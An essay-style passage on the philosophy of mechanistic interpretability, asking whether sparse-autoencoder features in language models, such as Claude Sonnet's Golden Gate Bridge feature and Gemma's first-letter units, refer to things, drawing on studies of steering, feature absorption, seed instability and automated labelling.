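Nobody can inspect 34 million units one by one, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts. They gave the model a phrase and ranked the units by their activation at a chosen word. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first. The next four were units for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

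They then gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any unit for every sentence. They also gave the model a photograph of the bridge. Because some units respond to almost any picture, they discarded the units that were active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the most active of the remaining units, ahead of two units for places and phone numbers in San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on text alone, so its response to the photograph must reflect a similarity between Sonnet's own activations for the picture and for the text.

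Anthropic announced that it had discovered the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in the model's "mind". That is a stronger claim than is required to label the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". The question here is only whether the feature refers to the bridge.

### Strong activations and weak ones

Templeton and colleagues measured the feature's specificity, meaning how often the bridge was relevant when the feature was active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0, for text with no connection to the bridge, to 3, for text that the label fits cleanly. The strong activations scored highly. Some weaker ones occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

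But weak activations are far more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and that the median activation occurs on text that Opus rated irrelevant to the bridge. It compares calling this the Golden Gate Bridge feature to calling water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that strong activations should count for more because removing them harms the model's predictions more. The invented figures below show how much the label's fit depends on how activations are counted.

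| Text | Number of activations | Strength of each | Share by number | Share by total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about the bridge | 50 | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| about related places | 150 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| unrelated | 800 | 0.25 | 80% | 20% |

We need to justify an activation cutoff by how the model uses the feature. If we ignore activations below 5, the label fits every remaining case, but choosing the cutoff for that reason is the same as choosing "dog" and then calling the foxes errors.

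The strength of the activation may represent something like confidence. If so, a faint activation on unrelated text need not be a mistake, just as a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry. Templeton and colleagues mention this explanation and several others, including interference between overlapping directions and flaws in the autoencoder. One could test the confidence explanation by setting the feature to low values and checking whether words about the bridge become slightly more probable, in proportion to those values. If they don't, the faint activations are probably noise, and the label needs to cover only the strong ones.

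Specificity also doesn't account for passages about the bridge to which the feature does not respond. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of text about a topic. As a simple start, the critic suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording how often the feature responds.

### Changing the feature and swapping places

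Templeton and colleagues also steered the model by fixing the feature at ten times its highest normal value. Sonnet normally said it had no physical form when asked about it. With the feature turned up, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version altered in this way.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, accept that a feature could correlate with the bridge without being about it, because any system that compresses text efficiently will have internal quantities that correlate with what the text describes. They regard the steering result as evidence that this feature is more than a correlate, since the model uses it to produce its answers. This is reasonable, but the steering set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, which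 gave the later layers values that never occurred in training. Their response is therefore an uncertain guide to what the feature does on ordinary text.

Experiments that leave the feature at ordinary strengths are more informative. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off the active features one at a time. The five that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" were labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. When the correct completion was instead his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered but the California one hardly did. Templeton and colleagues admit that they picked a favourable example.

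*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced which features affected which others in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features came from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates what the model's neurons compute. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals together activated features that made the model more likely to output "Austin".

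To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that aren't American states also worked in some cases but took a stronger intervention. Haiku also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

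Later work has found similar steps in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the Dallas prompt through single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and picked out 23 that fell into much the same groups. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) recovered a group of features for the intermediate place on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activation raised it.

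Other results show that a fitting label doesn't guarantee an effect. In *ADAG* (2026), which also used Llama, steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of only 53%, but steering a group labelled "western state capitals" left it at 96.5%. *MicroLens* (2026) used a small Gemma model and found that replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". At another position in the prompt, "Texas" could still be read from the activations, but the same replacement left the answer as "Austin". By the criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding, the second position carries information about Texas but doesn't represent it, at least for this task.

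### The bridge, its name or a kind of text

The bridge feature might stand for the bridge, its name, writing about it, or input that is likely to be followed by words about the bridge. Each interpretation implies a different pattern of activation.

| If the feature stands for | A Greek article about the bridge | "The colored bridge in SF" | A photograph of the bridge | An article about a racehorse called Golden Gate Bridge |
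|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bridge | active | active | active | inactive |
| its English name | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |
| its name in any language | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| writing about the bridge | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| input that words about the bridge are likely to follow | active | active | active | inactive |

Sonnet's feature is active in the first three cases. Nobody seems to have published a test like the racehorse case, but the first three are enough to make the name a poor candidate for the feature's content, especially since the model has another unit for phrases containing "Golden Gate". "Writing about the bridge" remains a candidate only if the response to the photograph is an error.

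The last row is harder to rule out, because training adjusts features according to what comes next. It would help to test a question such as "Does the Golden Gate Bridge have two towers? Answer yes or no", where the topic is the bridge but the next word is "Yes". If the feature stays strongly active at the end of the question, it is unlikely to mean that words about the bridge come next. The Dallas experiments offer indirect evidence of the same kind. Lindsey and colleagues found separate features for Texas and for saying "Austin", and changing the Texas features made the model say "Sacramento", not "California". A feature that only predicted its own label as the next word would not have had that effect.

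Templeton and colleagues used this sort of test more thoroughly on a feature that responded to a misspelled variable name in a computer program. It also responded to misspellings in two other programming languages but not to one in ordinary English, which ruled out "typo". It also responded to division by zero, which ruled out "typo in code", so they settled on "error in code". When they turned the feature up on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the result the program would have produced without the fault.

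It isn't obvious what it would mean for the bridge feature to be wrong. When the frog's detector responds, the content is probably that there is a fly *here*. When a language model reads a guidebook, there is no bridge nearby, but nobody would call the activation false for that reason. The activation could work like a name, which picks out the bridge without asserting anything, or like a short sentence, "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge", which is false of a passage about the racehorse. On the second reading, the feature concerns both the passage and the bridge, so "writing about the bridge" isn't a complete alternative to "the bridge". Anything that represents writing *as being about the bridge* must already represent the bridge. A fully separate alternative would be "text with a certain statistical pattern", which doesn't mention the bridge and corresponds to the pattern on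 the frog's retina.

### From the page back to the bridge

The distance problem is worse for text than for photographs. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge depends on the bridge through a writer, who may never have visited San Francisco and may have copied the facts from someone else.

Ogden and Richards discuss a human case of this (p. 11, quoted in Comas 2003, *Ogden & Richards's The Meaning of Meaning*). When we look at a coloured surface, they write, the relation between thought and referent is fairly direct. When we think of Napoleon, it may pass through a very long chain, from the word to a historian, then to a record made at the time, then to an eyewitness, and finally to Napoleon. Each link is a sign that someone interprets. For the bridge, the chain might run from the name on a web page to the page's author, then to a guidebook, then to a visitor who saw the bridge.

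The bridge is one of the feature's causes. If its builders had painted it blue, writers would have called it blue and Sonnet's weights would be different. Ogden and Richards also define the direction of a thought by what has caused similar thoughts, and the bridge has indirectly caused many of the feature's activations. But so have writers, guidebooks and patterns of tokens, and the tokens are more reliably connected to the activations than the bridge is. This alone doesn't show that the feature refers to tokens. The word "Napoleon" is also more reliably connected to a student's thoughts about Napoleon than the man himself is, yet the student can still think about the man.

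A better reason to stop at the text is that the student has experience the model lacks. On the theory as Ogden and Richards state it formally, a sign leads to a referent because earlier signs and earlier referents left their traces together, as gongs and the smell of dinner did for the dog. The student never met Napoleon, but the eyewitness saw him and the historian interprets the record. The student needs only the last link, from a word to what its writer was thinking of, and has learned how such links work from years of hearing people talk about things in plain view. A model trained only on text has no experience of words used in the presence of the things they refer to, even if its training text describes people pointing at bridges.

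The chain extends past the text to the bridge if other people's experience of words and things together is enough, but it ends at the text if the model needs such experience of its own. Ogden and Richards had no reason to choose between these conditions, because every reader they knew of met both.

They also held, on page 72, that a reference to a named individual is compound. A thought of the bridge might then combine references to bridges, to things in San Francisco and to orange things. Features sometimes seem to combine in this way. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could specify New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found units for only about 60% of them, so it may represent the rest by combinations. Whether a place has its own unit depends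 heavily on how often it appears in the text. In the largest autoencoder, a topic had an even chance of having its own unit if it occurred about once per 12 million tokens.

This makes it doubtful that a dedicated unit marks a special, simple kind of reference to the bridge. A unit labelled "San Francisco" in the smallest autoencoder corresponds to two units in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If a combination of units can refer to a London borough, the model would still represent the bridge even if an experimenter trained a smaller autoencoder that had no unit for it.

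Compound reference still requires a link to the world, because each part needs one. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) recall Stevan Harnad's thought experiment about someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, never to the things they refer to. Harnad raised this as a difficulty for programs that manipulate symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it also arises for language models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They call this the vector grounding problem and ask what could give a vector a meaning of its own, apart from what people read into it.

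### Words that refer and states that refer

Philosophers called externalists hold that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke's account of names is the usual example. On his account, people name a thing, and others learn the name from them, intend to use it for the same thing, and pass it on in a chain. Someone who learns Napoleon's name this way can refer to him while knowing almost nothing about him, or believing mostly falsehoods. This gives Kripke an advantage over the compound view. If a model learned from misprinted guidebooks that the bridge is in San Diego, a combination of "suspension bridge", "orange" and "in San Diego" would fit nothing, but Kripke's chain would still lead to the bridge.

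Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI. Their main example is an invented program, SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant a credit score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and Cappelen and Dever propose that the score is about the applicant's credit risk because of that history. They recognise that existing externalist theories fit human beings too closely, since a network may have no intention to use a name as others do. They therefore look for more abstract versions of the relations those theories describe, and suggest favouring, roughly, the version on which the people interpreting a system gain the most knowledge.

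On this proposal, "the bridge" is a good candidate for the content of Sonnet's feature. Someone who reads the feature that way can learn about the bridge from the model's answers, which is more useful than learning about patterns of tokens. The drawback is that the standard depends on interpreters. That may be acceptable for a credit score, which exists for people to read, but the bridge feature was not made for that purpose.

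Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), draw on the same tradition to argue that a model's words can refer even though the model doesn't interact with the world as ordinary speakers do. Their conclusion is plausible for this case. The steered Sonnet's sentence "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" was false, and the obvious reason is that the name refers to a bridge in California and Sonnet isn't a bridge.

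But the reference of a word on the screen doesn't determine the content of a state inside the model. A printer can print the bridge's name, and the name will refer to the bridge, though nothing in the printer represents it. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie asks her bank what one neuron's output, 13,483, means, and the bank similarly replies that only the network as a whole is informative. An internal state might also refer to something that the output doesn't mention. Haiku answered "Austin" without writing "Texas", yet the Texas features affected its answer. If those features refer to Texas, their reference doesn't come from any word in the output.

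An externalist who wants to extend the argument to features inside the model can use mental files, an idea that Cappelen and Dever also consider. On this theory, a person keeps a file of information about each thing they think about, and the file is about the thing that the information comes from, even if some of it is wrong. The bridge feature could serve as the label on such a file, since it connects mentions in several languages, pictures, and facts about colour and cables. Most of that information comes ultimately from the bridge, but all of it reached the model through text and images. The theory must therefore add that the relevant source is the thing the information describes rather than the text or image that supplied it, as we readily assume for human readers.

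Internalists object that something so far away cannot affect how the model works. A distant planet exactly like Earth could have its own orange bridge and its own writers, who happen to produce the same texts word for word. A model trained there in the same way would have the same weights as Sonnet. Externalists say that the two models' bridge features refer to different bridges, but internalists find it more useful to say that the features have the same content, because no experiment on the two models could distinguish them. On this view, a feature's meaning is its role among other features. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended a view of this kind in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), and argued that we can discover such meanings only by studying how a model's inner states relate to one another.

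Templeton and colleagues' map of the features near this one suggests what such a role might look like. The closest directions include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and the one for the Isle of Skye is further still. The internalist reply is strong as a claim about explanation, since everything a researcher can do to the model works through these internal relations, but it does not answer the question about reference. The role fits both bridges equally well, so if role were all there was to content, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be too specific, and the evidence would support at most "famous orange suspension bridge of such-and-such a kind".

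### What pictures and feedback change

Sonnet accepts images as well as text, and the photograph helped rule out the name as the feature's content. A photograph also shortens the chain from the bridge to the feature, because there is no author who could be lying or misinformed. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In one common way of training on images, a model learns to tell whether a caption belongs with a picture. It could do this perfectly even if every picture of the bridge showed a replica on a film set, because it only has to learn how pictures go with words, which is one more relation among its inputs. Images also aren't needed to form such features, since Llama 3.1 8B, which takes only text, has neurons for Texas that work much like Haiku's features.

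Pictures make it harder to name any single pattern that the feature depends on. Fodor argued that a person's thought of a cow doesn't depend on any one sign of cows, and the bridge feature likewise responds to text about the bridge in Greek and Chinese, to descriptions and to photographs. Dretske also wanted a system to be able to keep learning new signs of the same thing. Another of Sonnet's features, which responds to the names of functions that add numbers, comes close to this. It responds to a function name like "bar" when the program defines the function as addition, but not when the program defines it as multiplication. It still responds if "bar" only calls another function that adds. A researcher could test the bridge feature in a similar way by telling the model that a character calls the bridge "Big Red" and checking whether the feature responds to the nickname later in the story.

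What training rewards may matter more than the kind of input. Suppose 100 passages state the bridge's colour, with 60 saying "red" and 40 correctly saying "orange". With the same −ln p penalty as InceptionV1, a model that assigns 60% probability to "red" and 40% to "orange" has an average penalty of about 0.67. A model that favours the correct colour, assigning 90% to "orange" and 10% to "red", has an average penalty of about 1.42. When what writers say differs from the bridge's actual colour, this kind of training favours predicting what they say.

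That result counts against "the bridge" as the feature's content on theories that derive content from function. Responding to the bridge helps the model predict text only because text usually matches the facts. On Shea's theory, the feature's correlation with a kind of text therefore explains the model's success at prediction more directly than its correlation with the bridge does. Mallory reached a similar conclusion about word embeddings.

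Coelho Mollo and Millière find the missing connection in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If the judges know the bridge and prefer "orange", the model now does better by being right about the bridge than by matching the majority of writers. Its success then depends on the world, so the inner states that contribute to it can acquire the function of representing things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the model understands anything as a result. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that training can give a feature a function.

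This is the most promising answer for the bridge feature, because it explains why the content should be the bridge without relying on whoever later labels the feature. It has two weaknesses. Judges often know the bridge's colour only from reading, and may prefer an answer because it flatters them, so their feedback doesn't always trace back to the bridge itself. More seriously, perhaps none of the feedback Sonnet received concerned the bridge. Training would then have rewarded accuracy in general, and a defender would have to argue that the bridge feature shares this general function, as a new word in a guidebook shares the guidebook's purpose.

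Templeton and colleagues studied Sonnet after this later training, but they report that their method also works on the model before it. Someone could look for the bridge feature in both versions. If it responds to the same inputs and has the same effects in each, Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory could still imply that it refers to the bridge only in the later version. An internalist would then ask what this difference in reference explains. A change in the feature's effects would be more informative, for instance if it promoted "red" in the earlier version and "orange" in the later one.

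## A first-letter feature that misses some words

Testing whether a feature responds to every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge requires first deciding which passages are about the bridge. Spelling is easier to check, because nobody disputes which words begin with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test hundreds of sparse autoencoders. They found units that seem to mean "begins with S" but don't respond to some words that do.

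They worked mostly with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They prompted the model with a few examples, such as that "tartan" has the first letter T, and then asked for the first letter of a new word. For comparison with the autoencoders, they trained a linear probe for each letter. Each probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates words beginning with that letter from other words.

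In one autoencoder with about 16,000 units, unit 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it responded to every S-word and nothing else. But unit 6510 doesn't respond to "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Unit 1085 responds instead, and it also responds to "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

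Chanin and colleagues switched off the units that were active on "short" and measured the effect on the model's answer. Switching off unit 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S direction from unit 1085, switching it off made little difference, so the unit had been supplying the information that "short" begins with S. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the S direction as unit 6510's does, but unit 1085 was about five times as active. They call this feature absorption, because the more specific unit has absorbed part of the general unit's function.

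### Why the sparsity penalty produces the gap

The sparsity penalty favours absorption for the same reason that it favours a single unit for blue squares. The word "short" always starts with S, so one unit can represent both the word and its first letter, which avoids the added penalty for activating a second unit.

Suppose a layer has two values. The first is 1 for words that begin with S, and the second is 1 for the word "short". Then "sun" produces (1, 0) and "short" produces (1, 1). Ideally, unit A has the direction (1, 0), unit B has the direction (0, 1), and each unit reads off one value. With absorption, A keeps its direction but computes ReLU(first value − second value). B's direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1, and its activation is 1.41 times the second value.

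| Arrangement | Word | Unit A | Unit B | Rebuilt | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate units | sun | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | λ |
| separate units | short | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2λ |
| absorption | sun | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | λ |
| absorption | short | 0 | 1.41 | (1, 1) | 1.41λ |

Both arrangements rebuild both words perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. If 10 of every 100 S-words are "short", absorption lowers the total penalty from 110λ to about 104λ. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete, so training can reach complete absorption in small steps. Their proof lets B's direction grow longer, so that "short" adds only λ to the penalty, but the penalty also falls steadily if the directions keep a standard length.

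An experiment with four artificial features confirmed this. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the unit for the more general feature stopped responding to the combination. When the strength of the general feature varied a little, its unit still responded to a typical combination, but at 0.22 instead of 1. Some of the faint activations that make a label hard to assess may therefore result from partial absorption.

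The same conditions hold wherever one category falls inside another. Every beagle is a dog, so an autoencoder with a unit for beagles could have a "dog" unit that does not activate on beagles. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained themselves on two other language models. It was more common in autoencoders with more units and in those that allowed fewer units to be active at once. Adjusting these settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

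### Error, narrower content or wrong vehicle?

If unit 6510 means "begins with S", its inactivity on "short" looks like an error, but it is hard to say where the error lies. The model can spell the word, and the autoencoder did what its training rewarded, because not activating the unit lowered the penalty. The dog-head neuron's response to a fox counted as an error if training worked against it. By that test, unit 6510's inactivity is a success, and it is a failure only by the standard of a researcher who wanted an S detector.

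One could instead give the unit a narrower content, "begins with S and isn't 'short'". This fits the activations better, much as "dog or fox" fitted them better than "dog", and it raises the same suspicion that we are adjusting the label to remove the errors. It also describes what activates the unit but not what the unit adds to the layer. In the two-value example, A activates on S-words other than "short", but its direction is the S direction, so turning A up adds "begins with S" with no exception for "short". The narrower content therefore follows more naturally if content depends on what causes the activation, and the broader one if it depends on what the later layers receive.

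The third possibility is that the unit is the wrong vehicle, and the model represents the first letter with a direction. Units 6510 and 1085 would then be parts of an imperfect description of that direction. The S direction is present in the model's activations for both "short" and "sun", and the experiment with unit 1085 suggests that the model uses it. Unlike the other two answers, this one explains why the model spells "short" correctly even though its supposed S detector does not activate. The cat-and-car example suggested a similar correction, from the single neuron to the combination of neurons.

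This correction requires having the label before the vehicle. The researchers found the S direction by training a probe on words they had already sorted by first letter. Autoencoders are attractive because they can find features that nobody thought to look for, but for those features there is no probe to reveal the gaps.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of units, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each unit, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe briefly what the passages had in common. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the unit, and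 guessed which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct guesses.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly used another way to score labels, called fuzzing. Fuzzing marks words in each passage, and the judging model judges whether those words activate the unit. Simulation, an older method that takes more computation, uses a model to predict the unit's activations from the label and measures how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

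The strongest activations reveal little about which words a unit misses. A model given "sun", "seven" and "silver" will reasonably write "words that begin with S", because missed words such as "short" are not among the examples. The scoring step could catch the mistake but usually won't. Suppose that 8% of words begin with S and that the unit misses a tenth of them. The missed words then make up 0.8% of all words, while the unit is silent on 92.8% of all words. A test that uses 50 random words on which the unit is silent will include, on average, 50 × 0.8 ÷ 92.8, or about 0.4, missed S-words. The label "begins with S" would therefore score over 99% on average.

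A better test would choose examples that fit the label and check whether the unit responds to them. Fifty random words beginning with S would include about five that the unit misses. Such examples are easy to collect for spelling, but for a label such as "deception" someone would have to find them without using the unit. Chanin and colleagues give deceptive behaviour as a case where a missed example could matter a great deal.

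### Larger dictionaries and different seeds

Some of the units an autoencoder learns also depend on how many units it has. In one autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, one unit detects capital L and another detects lower-case l. Bricken and colleagues had called this feature splitting, and it does little harm as long as the two units together cover everything a single unit would have.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose members don't break down into simpler ones. They trained eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. To test completeness, they inserted units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction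 improved, the unit carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, so it was added twice. Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Leask and colleagues tested whether units break down further by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 units instead of on the model's activations. It represented each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones on average. The unit for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

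The Einstein result fits Ogden and Richards's view that a reference to a named individual is compound. But the simpler directions accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original ones, so there may also be something specific to Einstein. Some parts also look more like associations than components of a meaning, such as the part for Californian cities in the unit for the Android operating system.

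Even two autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each unit in one with a unit in the other and counted the pair as shared if both their input weights and their output directions were similar enough. Autoencoders with about 33,000 units, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their units. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

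A unit could have a good label without recurring in another autoencoder. One unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored about 0.87. Its nearest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. When Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained from nine seeds, about 35% of the units in a typical autoencoder still appeared in none of the other eight.

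Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the training on GPT-2 with 96 seeds. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they come from a different model and a smaller autoencoder, and the test compared only the units' output directions. Switching off stable units, those that recurred across runs, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable units more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

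The unstable units' individual directions changed from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space, so they weren't simply noise. Similarly, one can describe a position on a flat map by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west. To test whether this freedom in choosing axes could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but units for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. If a real network has such a plane, it may make more sense to ask what the plane represents than what one unit in it refers to, because the unit's direction is as arbitrary as the choice of axes on the map.

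Better methods can reduce the dependence on the seed. Training on more text lowered the share of unstable units until it levelled off at about 8%. Autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty, used in the calculation above, had almost no unstable units. However, they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for the newer type at a similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss in explained variance by pooling units from many runs, keeping those that recurred most often and training the result briefly. Other researchers have tied units to examples in the data, arranged them in a fixed order or combined several autoencoders.

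These methods make units more reproducible, but a reproducible unit can still miss some words. The sparsity penalty favors absorption regardless of the seed, so an S detector that fails to fire on "short" could well appear in many runs.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether label scores depend on the network having learned anything. They took Pythia language models of several sizes, replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and judged the labels for 100 units from each autoencoder. For the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion weights, the labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, but the difference was clearer in smaller models. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each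 word, the scores fell to about chance.

These labels could accurately describe what activates the units. Most words are rare, and even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a unit can respond to "short" without the network having learned anything about the word. The units in random networks responded to a narrower range of words, often only one, and didn't become more abstract in later layers as the units in trained networks did, but the label scores alone did not show these differences.

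When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, many of the labels still scored well. On theories that derive content from function, the units in such a model have no content, because neither selection nor learning gave them a function. A high label score is therefore weak evidence for a claim about reference. Reproducibility is a better guide, because most of the stable units disappeared when the weights were random.

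Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, the direction of each unit had to stay close to its random starting direction. This version's labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder. It scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the normally trained one, on an editing test in which the experimenter changes the model's output about which country Paris is in without changing its output about which language people speak there.

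This is less damaging than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A direction can satisfy that rule and still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction, so training can still change it a good deal. When the directions couldn't move at all, the editing score fell to around 0.6 and the reconstruction became much worse. Even so, a score of 0.6 with random directions casts doubt on any argument that a unit must be one of the network's own features because steering with it works.

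Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

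### Resemblance by chance

If different autoencoders find different features in the same network, we might try comparing whole networks instead. The usual method measures how similarly one network responds to each pair of inputs, then checks whether a second network has the same pattern of similarities. Two networks would match on beagles, terriers and boats, for example, if both responded alike to beagles and terriers and differently to boats. Huh and colleagues based their claim about convergence on such comparisons.

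A simple example with single units illustrates Gröger and colleagues' objection that chance produces more matches in larger models. If five of ten photographs show dogs, and units are active or inactive on each photograph at random, the probability that a unit is active on exactly the five dogs is 1 in 1,024. The expected number of these perfect "dog detectors" is 0.5 among 512 units and 128 among 131,072. More photographs would remove most of them, but researchers who search a large network for the best match always need to ask how good a match chance alone would have produced.

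Landau and Keren conclude that without a better criterion for content, researchers may mistake accidental correlations for representation. Gröger and colleagues take the local resemblances that survived the correction to suggest that models share structure relevant to particular tasks. Building on this idea, Landau and Keren doubt that it makes sense to ask what a model represents apart from any task. They recommend identifying the vehicles first, then working out how each contributes to success or failure and which later parts of the model use it.

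### Is the label only a gloss?

The gong's sound and the activity that Lettvin and colleagues recorded in the frog's nerve fibres existed independently of any theory of reference, so we could ask what they referred to without first showing that they were there. But an autoencoder's units depend on its size, random seed and sparsity penalty. Before asking whether unit 6510 refers to S-words, we need a reason to think that the network itself has a state corresponding to that unit. Otherwise we would be assigning a referent to something that another training run might not have produced.

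Shani (2026) draws a similar lesson in *From Found to Designed*, arguing that looking for recognisable concepts in a language model after training gives a weaker guarantee that they are really there than other ways of giving a model such concepts. Shani argues that it would be better to build them into the model's design, but adds that we would still need to distinguish a concept the model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with the test for it.

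The philosopher Frances Egan offers a way to use labels without settling what a state refers to. For example, a computational theory of edge detection specifies the mathematical function that the visual system computes from the pattern of light on the retina. Scientists also say that the output represents edges, because in our surroundings sharp changes in light usually come from the edges of objects. On Egan's view, only the mathematical description belongs to the theory proper. Talk of edges is a gloss that connects the calculation to the task we want to understand, and which gloss is best depends partly on our interests.

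This suits autoencoders rather well. The mathematical description of unit 6510 is a weighted sum followed by a threshold, and "begins with S" is a convenient gloss on it. Two autoencoders can give different glosses on the same layer without either being wrong. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose describe an autoencoder's units as a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Both positions fit Egan's view of content, though neither requires it.

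Shea and others who think that content is real would reply that it helps explain the model's behavior. A complete list of the model's weights would let us calculate that it answers "S" for "short", "sun" and a word it has never seen in this kind of prompt, but the list wouldn't explain why these answers are all correct. They are correct because the model has a state that varies with the first letter and uses that state to answer. Egan can accept this explanation and say that the purpose of a gloss is to provide it.

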